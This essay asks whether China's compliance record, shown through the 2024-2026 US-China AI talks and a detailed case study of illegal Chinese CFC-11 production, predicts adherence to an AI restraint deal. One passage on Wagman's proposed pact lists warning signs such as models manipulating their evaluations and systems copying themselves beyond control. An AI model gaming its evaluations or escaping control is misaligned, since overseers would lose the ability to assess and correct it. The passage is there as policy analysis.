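# China's compliance with international commitments as evidence about AI restraint

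## What China is being asked to promise on AI, and why its record is cited

China's record on international commitments often comes up in the debate over whether the United States and China could agree to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The two countries have the world's leading AI industries, and neither wants to slow down while the other carries on. People who doubt that a deal would hold often argue that the Chinese government has broken promises on other matters and would break this one too. The deal would involve a promise of AI restraint, in which a state agrees to limit, delay or rule out some development or use of advanced AI.

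Chris McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that even if China signed an AI agreement, nobody could verify it and China would be unlikely to abide by it. He wrote that China's "track record of abiding by arms control commitments it does make is poor". McGuire was writing shortly before President Donald Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026 to meet President Xi Jinping. He is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden.

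McGuire cites no cases to support the claim about China's record. The evidence he presents alongside it is about China's reluctance to sign agreements. China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States. Prominent strategists in China's armed forces see arms control as a contest in which the strongest states try to keep their lead, and they partly blame the Soviet collapse on concessions to Washington. This is decent evidence about how hard a bargain would be to reach, but weak evidence about whether China keeps the agreements it signs. It might even suggest that China does keep them, since a government that expected to ignore its promises would have less reason to be wary of making them.

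Other critics name specific cases. An essay from Brookings, a Washington think tank, mentions Xi's public pledge at the White House in 2015 that China would not militarize its outposts in the South China Sea, which analysts often cite as a broken promise. It also describes how the Phase One trade deal of 2020 influenced the views of Trump's officials. China agreed in that deal to raise its purchases of American goods and services to at least $200 billion above 2017 levels, but it fell short. In Congress, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, voiced the same doubt without naming a case. Semafor quoted him as unsure that China "is a trustworthy partner", while the Republican James Lankford wanted a dialogue that could lead to some kind of international agreement.

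### Compliance, commitments and verification

A state complies with a commitment when its conduct matches what the commitment requires, whatever the reason. A government that promises not to build a weapon it never wanted complies, and so does one that gives up a weapon it wanted badly. Likewise, a state fails to comply whether its leaders ordered the breach or a provincial official ignored it. Predicting a state's future conduct from its record therefore requires knowing why it complied or failed to, as well as whether it did.

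A binding commitment, usually a treaty, creates duties in international law. A state that breaks one has acted unlawfully, and other states may have some legal remedy. Most summit statements are political commitments, which rest only on the word of those who made them, so a state that breaks one loses only goodwill and reputation. Critics of China's record often list the two kinds together, although a ratified treaty creates legal duties that a spoken pledge on the White House lawn does not.

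Verification means that others check, through measurement, inspection or intelligence, whether a state is keeping its promise. It is separate from legal force. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is legally binding but has no inspectors. Xi's South China Sea pledge had no legal force, but anyone with satellite photographs could see what China was building on the outposts.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed since 2024

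The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to McGuire, the Americans sent technical experts, who set out the areas of greatest shared risk, while the Chinese sent diplomats, who complained about US export controls on AI chips. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Direct official contact on AI safety then stopped. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* calls this a two-year freeze.

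The debut of Mythos, a powerful system from the American company Anthropic, alarmed the US and Chinese governments, and they began quiet discussions about an emergency channel, according to officials quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Brookings recounts that when China's foreign ministry confirmed the outcome on 19 May, its spokesman spoke of a dialogue.

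The talks took place in September. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Laurie Chen, 2026) had reported plans for the first official discussions of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. The Chinese commerce ministry later described the session as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Later that month Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, exchange views on risks and benefits, and talk again in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The governments also agreed to sign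 a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) pointed out that there was still no formal AI agreement.

In November Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He said the two countries were still setting it up, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen, and the next day Bessent announced an understanding on military AI.

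| Commitment | What it requires | Could outsiders check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Hardly. The evidence sits inside command systems that both states keep secret |
| AI dialogue, May 2026 | Officials meet and talk | Yes. Both governments announce the meetings |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | The two governments set up a line for AI incidents | They can test the line. Silence about an incident would come to light only if the other side learned of the incident in some other way |
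| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | By the American account, humans take part in major military decisions | Hardly, and the governments have not said what counts as "major" |

All four are political commitments, and the announcements do not provide for inspections. The September wording does not define an incident or require anyone to report one, so a government could comply by keeping the line open and never using it.

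A more basic problem with the Shenzhen understanding is that only one party has described it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent describing two different promises. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved, a much narrower promise that would leave room for autonomous weapons in smaller actions. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains neither promise. It reports Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but doesn't mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans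 in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. If Chinese forces one day let an AI system start a major strike, Chinese officials could answer American accusations of a broken promise by saying that Xi never made one.

### The stricter limits that some people want

None of these commitments would slow AI development in either country. (Some Chinese AI companies have also made safety pledges, but those are promises by firms, not the state.) The argument about China's record arises from proposals that would require far more. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the advance of dangerous AI capabilities. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group that regards superintelligent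 AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Coalition members would restrict the scale of AI training runs and ban dangerous lines of research, while people kept access to current, safe applications. Verification is central to the proposed agreement because the parties do not trust each other.

A halt of this kind would stop both countries where they stood, leaving China behind the United States in AI for as long as it lasted. McGuire estimated the gap at about eight months when he wrote, and argued that China's leaders believe they can close it. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, and each government would have to worry about secret work by the other. A government can hold meetings and keep a telephone line open without accepting any of these losses or risks, so good conduct under the 2024 to 2026 commitments would be weak evidence that China, or the United States,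 would keep to a halt.

### Four views of what to do

McGuire wants Washington to put pressure on China first by closing the loopholes through which Chinese firms buy, rent or smuggle American chips. He would allow a dialogue on AI safety in the meantime, but keep it separate from export controls. He estimates that much tighter controls could widen the American lead to eighteen or twenty-four months. He argues that China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would be far more likely to comply with any agreement it signed because it would fear that the United States, with superior models, would detect violations and retaliate.

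That last step fits poorly with McGuire's claim that any agreement would be impossible to verify. If better American models would let Washington catch a breach, verification depends on capability and could improve. Perhaps he means only that nobody could verify a deal signed today. In that case he is objecting to the timing of an agreement, and his argument depends less on China's past conduct than it first appears to.

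Pressure may also not work as McGuire expects. Chinese commentators say that further curbs would only push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency, Asia Times reported before the September summit. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but Bessent himself observed in November that Chinese buyers were placing few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip open to them under licence, while China tried to build its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. US policy has moved part of the way towards McGuire's position. The Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, including on access through rented computing power abroad, AsiaOne reported. But the September talks on AI took place within a trade negotiation, against McGuire's advice to keep the two subjects apart.

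The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, favours talking with China about AI without signing any agreement. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* bases the argument on two treaties. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers accepted limits on battleship tonnage. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built warships without regard to them, while the remaining members had planned their fleets around those limits. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union stayed a member and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street expects AI to be at least as hard to police, because "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain" and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it.

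Neither example involves Chinese conduct, so this argument would stand even if China's record were spotless. The biological weapons case supports it well. The naval case is less apt, because rivals could count tonnage and Japan left openly. The problem there was that leaving was easy. Inspectors could not have fixed that, though longer notice periods or agreed penalties might have. R Street makes modest recommendations: crisis channels, voluntary norms and continuous conversation, modeled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The September channel fits that advice closely.

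Shlomit Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact is possible anyway. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, used to head Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing. In an earlier article, she urged governments to bring in people with experience of turning shared risk into binding commitments between parties that do not trust each other. She agrees with the doubters that restraint is rational for one side only if it is confident enough that the other is restrained too, and that the United States and China are unlikely to agree soon on surveillance, censorship or military use. But she thinks they could agree on a short list of catastrophes, such as losing control of systems that copy themselves or that speed up the development of their own successors.

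Her pact would therefore require the parties to slow or pause specified kinds of development only when warning signs, agreed in advance, showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. Her examples include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual jumps in computing use. She concedes that perfect verification is impossible and aims instead to "make cheating sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that keeping the agreement becomes the better strategy.

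If that target is within reach, China's record matters much less, because the pact would rely on China's interests rather than its good faith. R Street denies that it is. Most of Wagman's warning signs arise inside laboratories, where a foreign government cannot easily look. Computing use is the most likely exception, since large data centres are hard to hide. Wagman notes that independent evaluators working inside companies, which Anthropic's chief executive had proposed, would not settle the matter between rival states.

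The remaining camp sees a real opening in Chinese statements. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing sees encouraging signs that China and the United States are converging on the importance of AI safety, and wants both governments to move quickly. Three American researchers visited Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss the loss of control over AI. They wrote in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* that the trip had persuaded them there was a basis for structured dialogue. According to a less hopeful analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the May summit's value lies more in a shared understanding of bottom lines and continued talks than in any breakthrough. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, also finds a "narrow opening". She adds that American AI companies like to cite China as the reason they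 cannot slow down, though their fiercest competition seems to be with one another.

These observations bear on whether Chinese officials and experts see a danger that they share with Americans. McGuire accepts that there is one. He writes that both countries would suffer if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, and that dealing with such risks will eventually require cooperation. But he disagrees with the optimists about the Chinese government's priorities, and thinks it cares more about catching up. Friendly statements at a summit are easy to make and cannot settle that disagreement. It would be much stronger evidence if China accepted a limit that slowed its own developers and let others check its compliance, but so far neither government has offered to do this.

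## How to tell central policy, weak enforcement and evasion apart

When a Chinese factory, ministry or army unit does something an agreement forbids, foreign critics usually say that China broke its word. That may be true in three different ways, because the breach may reflect central policy, weak enforcement or evasion.

Disputed conduct is central policy when China's leadership chose it openly, often arguing that it is lawful. It is an enforcement gap when Beijing meant to comply but firms or local officials did not. It is deliberate evasion when the state knowingly broke a promise and hid the breach. If a factory owner makes a banned chemical and hides it from inspectors, the case is an enforcement gap, because the owner is deceiving the Chinese state too. It would be evasion only if the state knew about the factory and concealed it from other countries.

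Some cases are mixed. In a tolerated breach, the central government knew, or could easily have known, and did not act. This can happen without an order from Beijing, for example when an official suspects that a profitable industry is cheating and decides not to ask.

The three explanations call for different remedies. Better instruments and training can close an enforcement gap, and Beijing would have some reason to accept them. They would not stop evasion, which other states have to detect for themselves. If the dispute is over central policy, other states already know what China is doing and need tighter wording or a better deal.

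### Why Beijing's orders go unheeded

Many specialists on Chinese politics see the state as more loosely organized than a single chain of command, which makes enforcement gaps more plausible. In the late 1980s the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg developed a model now called "fragmented authoritarianism", which Lieberthal restated in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992), a volume he edited with David Lampton. In this model, authority below the very top is split among bodies that often cannot give one another orders, so a policy that needs several of them moves forward only when they strike a bargain. The economic reforms of the 1980s made this fragmentation worse, because local governments gained money outside the central budget and became less responsive to demands from above.

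Local officials also had reasons to resist. The political scientist Yeling Tan writes in *How the WTO Changed China* that governors and mayors compete with their neighbours to produce higher growth, and have enough freedom to reinterpret or even subvert Beijing's guidelines. A mayor who hopes to be promoted for local growth gains little by closing a busy factory to comply with a treaty. The inspectors who should close it have often worked for a bureau that the same local government funds and whose chief it helps choose.

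Local governments in China also constantly flouted domestic environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics. Those breaches did not involve deceiving a foreign government, so a flouted rule is not in itself a sign of bad faith towards other countries. But the group adds that provinces overrode safety rules in the name of central demands, such as economic growth. Beijing did not order the pollution, but it rewarded officials who allowed it, so some enforcement gaps are close to tolerated breaches.

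When a problem becomes embarrassing or dangerous, Beijing often responds with a campaign in which inspectors across the country concentrate on one kind of offence for a few months, then move on. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes two nationwide campaigns, each about three months long, against CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer. Pressure from the central government can overcome local protection for a while, but firms that escape notice can expect the inspectors to leave.

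After China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, different levels of its government changed industrial policy in different ways, which suggests that the state was not acting as one body. Tan (2020), in *Disaggregating "China, Inc."*, used machine learning to sort the language of Chinese industrial regulations from 1978 to 2014 into three strategies: setting rules for a market, steering firms with incentives such as tax breaks, and replacing the market with state commands. Tan said in a talk on the book *Disaggregating China, Inc* that the collection contained more than 43,000 documents. After 2001 the central government issued many more market rules, while provinces turned more to incentives and local governments below them turned more to commands. Tan argues that they diverged because Beijing has to answer to other WTO members in Geneva, while a city or province does not.

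This supports the model, with two qualifications. First, documents record what governments announced, which may differ from what their officials did. Second, Tan found that the central government's own drive for market rules lost momentum before the 2008 financial crisis, a change that local disobedience can't explain.

Lieberthal also cautioned against applying the model too broadly. The research behind it came overwhelmingly from economic agencies, where foreign scholars could get interviews. The chapters in the 1992 volume on the military, education and personnel found much less bargaining, and the top leaders could still impose almost any decision they agreed on. Weak enforcement is therefore a much more believable explanation for violations by a chemical factory than for violations by a weapons laboratory.

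Xi has since gathered more power at the centre. Lim (2021), in *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, looked for the effects in military-civil fusion, a programme to make China's defence and civilian industries work together. Xi has chaired the commission in charge of it since 2017, but Lim could not conclude that the old fragmentation had gone, because the agencies involved still seemed to want different things. Lim also suggested that the centre might be holding back deliberately to encourage local initiative, in which case some of what looks like weak control is central policy.

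### Six questions to ask of each case

The table shows what each explanation would lead one to expect.

| Question | Central policy | Enforcement gap | Deliberate evasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What exactly did the text require? | Something vague enough for Beijing to defend its conduct | Control over many firms or local bodies | Restraint by the state itself |
| Who gained? | The country, by the leadership's own account | Firms and the local officials who rely on them | The armed forces or another central body |
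| Could Beijing have seen the breach with the means it had? | Yes, the conduct was open | No, or only with great effort | Yes, state bodies took part or knew |
| Were official reports false? | No, officials admit the conduct | Perhaps, but central officials believed them | Yes, and central officials knew |
| What happened after exposure? | Beijing defended the conduct and carried on | Beijing punished offenders and repaired its controls | Beijing denied the breach and blocked inquiries |
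| Did the conduct return? | It never stopped | It may, once inspectors leave | It may, in a better-hidden form |

Any of these signs can mislead. Vague wording in a commitment usually suggests central policy, but a state can also use a vague clause to test what it can get away with. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required the United States and the Soviet Union to place certain radars on the edge of their territory. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) reports that the Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, which was arguably within the rule. The United States did not react. The next radar, at Krasnoyarsk, was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and some observers thought American silence had encouraged the Soviet Union to go further.

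The treaty's wording also determines whether the state breached it. If the treaty requires a government only to pass and enforce a law, some illegal production by firms does not necessarily put the state in breach. Some treaties instead set a national limit on production, which a government does not meet just by passing a law.

Identifying who gained from a breach shows who had a motive, but not whether the state ordered it. Almost any profitable breach helps the Chinese state in some way, because private profits add to growth and state-owned firms belong to the government. Chayes and Chayes point out that inspectors found Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, but few people would conclude that either government wanted Iraq to have the bomb.

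Whether Beijing could have detected a breach depends on the equipment it had at the time, which may have been worse than that of foreign scientists. In the CFC-11 case, Yang reports that China told other governments its monitoring system was "extremely weak", and that inspectors could not find the gas without testing the chemical blends that contained it. This supports weak enforcement as the explanation. But a government that would rather not know about a breach can also leave its regulator without instruments, and outsiders can rarely tell that choice from neglect.

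A false report to an international body does little to prove that central officials lied. They compile many national figures from numbers that firms and local governments supply, so they can pass on a county's false figures without knowing it. An early denial also proves little, because an official who knows nothing and one who is covering up will probably say the same thing. Internal documents that contradict the published figures would be far better evidence of evasion, but foreign governments rarely obtain them.

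Beijing may crack down quickly because it has just learned of the offence, or because foreigners have found out about something it had known for years. The effort and commitment a response requires are more informative than its speed. A three-month campaign requires little of either, whereas permanent monitoring, heavier penalties and access for outsiders are harder to abandon once attention fades. Even these measures only show that Beijing wants to comply from now on, not whether it knew about the offence before.

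If the conduct returns after a crackdown, the crackdown may have been a show, or it may have been a real enforcement campaign whose effects faded when it ended. A second episode of the same kind looks more like a tolerated breach, because after the first exposure Beijing knows which industry to watch and what to look for. If the conduct doesn't seem to return, that is reassuring only if someone is still measuring it.

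The questions about what Beijing could see and whether it knew its reports were false deserve the most weight, because Beijing's knowledge distinguishes evasion and tolerated breach from an enforcement gap. They are also the hardest to answer. Without evidence of what Beijing knew, the answers to the other four questions can make one explanation more likely but can't rule out the rest.

### The dispute over why states lapse

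Chayes and Chayes, two American lawyers, argued that states rarely break treaties deliberately, but they did not claim to have proved it. They thought nobody could measure how well states comply in general, and asked how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. A single score for China's trustworthiness would have the same problem.

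They offer three more common reasons for a lapse: treaty language is often ambiguous, governments may lack the capacity to do what they promised, and large social or economic changes take time. Capacity matters most when a treaty regulates private conduct. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only states test them. Cutting sulphur pollution requires laws, inspectors, technical knowledge and money, and even rich countries have trouble building such a system. The natural remedies are clearer rules, assistance and patience.

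Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance is generally good but thought that Chayes and Chayes and their allies had drawn the wrong lesson from it. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals. She finds about as few mistakes at their concerts as at those in a rival district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise pick treaties they can keep, and this selection effect makes their compliance records look better than they would if the promises were harder.

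The depth of a commitment is how far it requires a state to do what it would not have done anyway. Downs and colleagues illustrate why deeper commitments are harder to enforce with a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without cooperation. A deal to cut tariffs by 5 per cent survives if each country would respond to cheating by suspending the deal for two rounds. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, so the punishment has to grow too. Even a threat to abandon the deal for ever cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but only the general pattern matters for the argument.

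Ambiguity and incapacity do not explain every treaty violation. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which R Street cites as a warning about AI agreements, Japan broke the rules systematically and often secretly. Its cruiser Atago was 20 per cent larger than announced, and the United States failed to detect most of the Japanese violations. Tonnage was therefore harder to verify than it might seem, and the treaty's problems went beyond Japan's open withdrawal. The United States also broke the limits, with the aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga at nearly 36,000 tons each against a maximum of 33,000.

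Both theories are general, but they suggest where China's lapses should occur. If Chayes and Chayes are right, most lapses will involve vague promises or large numbers of firms, and they should become less common as rules become clearer and regulators improve. China should also have a good record on promises that require only restraint by the state. Downs and colleagues would expect China to keep commitments that require little change in its behavior, and to have more trouble wherever it gains from cheating and punishment is weak, including in areas that Beijing fully controls. If they are right, helping regulators would achieve little unless cheating also became more likely to be detected and punished.

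Weak regulation can fit both theories. Downs and colleagues argue that political leaders deliberately keep the penalties in trade agreements low so that they can break the rules when domestic pressure becomes strong. Beijing could similarly choose to leave a regulator short of staff or instruments, and the result would look like a lack of capacity. The theories differ more clearly over promises that the state could easily keep but would gain from breaking, such as a ban on secret weapons work, but outsiders usually have the least evidence about those promises.

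## Banned CFC-11 from Chinese foam factories

CFC-11, or trichlorofluoromethane, is a gas that manufacturers used for decades as a refrigerant and to expand polyurethane, the stiff foam that insulates buildings and refrigerators. It also destroys the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. China had promised to stop making CFC-11 by 2010, but some Chinese factories continued, and most of the world learned of this from foreign scientists in 2018.

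### What the Montreal Protocol required

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which China joined in 1991, phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Yang writes that industrialized countries had to give up CFCs by 1995, while developing countries, including China, had until 2010. The treaty limits each country's total production and consumption, so a secret factory's output counts against China even though Chinese law forbids it.

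Rich countries help to pay for the change through the Multilateral Fund, and China has received more from it than any other country. In 2011 the Fund granted China $265 million to cut its use of HCFCs, the milder chemicals that replaced CFCs, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2011). The UN Environment Programme's *Statement by the Chair of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* states that countries must report what they produce and consume, and must meet agreed terms before the Fund releases each instalment. However, unregistered workshops do not appear in these reports or apply for grants.

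By November 2017, eastern China had been emitting large amounts of illegal CFC-11 for about four years, yet China's official record looked excellent. *Chilling News*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, notes that China's environment ministry won an award that month for leadership in carrying out ozone policy. China had also concentrated legal production of ozone-depleting chemicals in about 50 companies, which worked under quotas and frequent inspection.

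### Why foam makers went back to a banned gas

Most of the illegal gas went to the foam industry, whose small firms were much harder to supervise than the 50 chemical producers. CFC-11 was cheaper than the main legal alternative, HCFC-141b, and foamed better. Global Insulation reported that one company representative put the price difference at $150 a tonne.

Two government policies increased the incentive to use CFC-11. In 2012 China tightened its energy and fire standards for buildings, which raised demand for good insulation. In 2013 it began to restrict HCFC-141b, the legal alternative, because the Montreal Protocol also phases out HCFCs. HCFC-141b became scarcer and more expensive just as builders needed more foam, so China's efforts to comply with the HCFC phase-out made it more profitable to violate the earlier ban on CFCs.

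New York Times reporters visited Xingfu, a town in Shandong province with about 1,700 businesses making cooking and refrigeration equipment. In their account, published by Pulse Kenya as *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to china*, a refrigerator maker explained why he chose the cheaper agent: "That's how we survived." He said that nobody had come to check what he used, and that officials had first told him in 2017 about the damage to the atmosphere. While he was talking, four officials walked in and closed his factory.

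### How scientists traced the emissions

Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, so scientists expected emissions to continue after 2010, but they also expected the amount in the atmosphere to keep falling at a steady pace. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in Nature that since 2013 the fall had been about half as fast as between 2002 and 2012. They calculated that the world must have been emitting about 13,000 tonnes a year more than before, give or take 5,000, even though countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The team concluded that somebody was making new CFC-11, probably in East Asia.

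The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, then contacted 25 Chinese foam makers and suppliers through online trading sites to find out who was using CFC-11. Of the 21 that replied, 18 said they used it, according to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). The 18 firms were in ten provinces, and EIA's *Blowing It* concluded that they represented "common practice across the industry". EIA used the companies' statements to estimate that China emitted about 10,300 to 12,200 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2012 to 2017, enough to account for most of the global rise.

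That was a lot to infer from 21 firms that were not chosen at random, and salesmen exaggerate. One supplier quoted in PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* thought the market had ten times as much CFC-11 as HCFC-141b. China's production quota for HCFC-141b was a little over 60,000 tonnes, so this would have meant about 600,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, far more than any estimate based on atmospheric measurements. But the basic finding held up. EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* reported that laboratories had found CFC-11 in foam samples from companies EIA had investigated.

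Stronger evidence about quantity came from two stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Their instruments record a low background level of CFC-11 when the wind comes from the open ocean, and the level spikes when the air has crossed a place that releases the gas. Researchers use weather models to work out where the air behind each spike had been. Axios' *Chinese factories are using banned ozone-depleting chemicals* (2019) explains that they traced the emissions to two provinces, Shandong and Hebei.

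A single jump in the readings is weak evidence of where the gas came from, because the air may have passed over several provinces on its way. As readings accumulate over years of changing winds, fewer patterns of emissions fit them all. The researchers use a method called inverse modelling to calculate which pattern fits best and how far off it might be.

In May 2019, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, with an uncertainty of about 3,000 tonnes either way. Their four separate models all showed the largest increases in Shandong and Hebei, but they could not narrow the location down further than the province.

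The increase in eastern China made up 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, though both figures behind that percentage are uncertain. A later paper on a related gas, *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, puts eastern China's share at around 60 per cent. The source of the rest is unknown, mainly because stations can only measure the air that reaches them. Gosan and Hateruma get little air from western and southern China, and few stations cover the rest of Asia, Africa or South America. The remaining emissions could have come from other parts of China or from other countries, so they are not evidence for or against Beijing's compliance.

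### What Chinese inspectors found

EIA gave Chinese officials the names of 19 companies in June and early July 2018. At a meeting of the treaty's members that July, the Chinese delegation condemned the group's report as "baseless accusations". It said that nine of the companies had shown no sign of CFC-11 and that the other ten cases were still open. The delegation was more polite about the *Nature* paper, though it suggested scientists might warn the countries concerned before publishing. By August the Chinese embassy in London had reported that CFC-11 was found at one of the 19 firms and not at 12 others, with six cases unresolved, according to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*.

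Inspectors also demolished two secret plants in July. China described both to the treaty's members in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). One stood behind a seafood workshop in Dandong, in Liaoning province, and held production equipment and raw material but no finished gas. The other, in an idle factory in Henan province, held 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11.

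Between August and October 2018 the ministry's inspectors visited 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 at ten. That is less than 1 per cent of the companies visited, but they tested products at only 394, and ten out of 394 would be about 2.5 per cent. They fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan, or roughly $200,000.

The inspectors' 2.5 per cent is still far below the 18 out of 21 that EIA counted. Approaching firms that advertised to strangers online would have raised EIA's figure, and months of international publicity before the inspections would have lowered the inspectors' figure. Some firms also knew when to expect inspectors. Staff at a Hebei factory had told EIA that they received tips about central inspections, and said, "Our workers pile up all the materials and hide them."

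The amounts that officials seized were tiny compared with the amounts in the air.

| What was measured | Tonnes of CFC-11 |
| --- | --- |
| Seizures in 14 cases, 2010 to mid-2018 | 84 |
| Seizure in Henan, July 2018 | 29.9 |
| Seizure at another Henan plant, May 2019 | 13 |
| Output of one Shandong plant over 11 months, 2011 to 2012 | about 1,100 |
| Extra emissions from eastern China, each year from 2014 to 2017 | 7,000 (plus or minus 3,000) |
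| Illegal production that experts for the Montreal Protocol estimated, each year | 40,000 to 70,000 |

Estimated production is much higher than emissions because foam traps most of the gas and releases it slowly. Producing that much would have taken at least 30 plants the size of the Shandong one.

The amount of CFC-11 seized in a raid can understate a plant's annual output, because a plant that ships every week keeps little in stock. But the raw material found also suggests that the raided plants were too small to explain the emissions. The three plants that inspectors closed in 2018 and 2019 held about 250 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, enough to make at most about 220 tonnes of CFC-11. Cooling Post quoted EIA's Clare Perry as saying that sites of this size could not account for the estimated production. Inspectors either missed most of the industry or arrived after most of it had shut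 down or moved.

Chinese officials preferred a third explanation, that the foreign estimates were wrong. *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used* (Hou, 2019) quotes a centre under the environment ministry, which relied on calculations by the foam industry's own association. The association found that sales of legal foaming agents matched foam output, and that firms therefore could not have used much CFC-11. Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, told Caixin that if only a tenth of the gas escapes when firms use it, 7,000 tonnes of emissions imply about 70,000 tonnes of use. He asked who could be using that much, since it exceeds the entire quota for HCFC-141b.

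That was a reasonable question in May 2019, but the argument depended on sales and output figures from the industry under suspicion. Another Chinese expert, Yao Bo, thought the foreign estimate might be off by nearly half. Rigby's team had already allowed for an error of that size, and the true figure could just as well have been higher than their estimate. Later changes in the atmosphere largely settled the matter.

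### Did exposure stop the production?

In 2019 eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11, about 10,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014 to 2017 and slightly less than before the surge began. Emissions could fall that much only if they had been at least that large, so the claim that large-scale use was impossible was wrong. Measurements from the stations also showed that foam and other stores in eastern China held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013. That is about 900 times the amount officials reported seizing from 2010 to 2019, and it will leak out slowly for many years.

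By July 2021 the treaty's scientific panel judged that emissions were declining and would not significantly delay the ozone layer's recovery, according to IISD's *Summary report, 14–17 July 2021* (2021). Montzka had thought that continued emissions might delay the recovery by nearly a decade.

Production of CFC-11 seems to have started falling before emissions did, and probably before the Nature paper of May 2018 and the crackdown that followed. Carbon tetrachloride is the main ingredient of CFC-11, and some of it escapes during production. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier estimates that carbon tetrachloride emissions from eastern China fell from 11.9 thousand tonnes in 2014 to 8.8 thousand in 2017 and 6.0 thousand in 2018. These figures are yearly averages with wide margins of error, so they can't show which month production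 began to fall.

Chinese officials had taken some steps of their own by then. Shandong had closed 15 makers of CFC-11 and a similar chemical between 2013 and 2015. The Xingfu refrigerator maker's story suggests officials were warning firms in 2017. In January 2018 the environment ministry tightened its controls on carbon tetrachloride. Dialogue Earth, a website that covers the environment in Asia, also mentions these controls. Beijing may have heard about the scientists' suspicions, since Montzka discussed the uneven decline of CFC-11 at two conferences in 2016, but there is no evidence that this prompted the controls.

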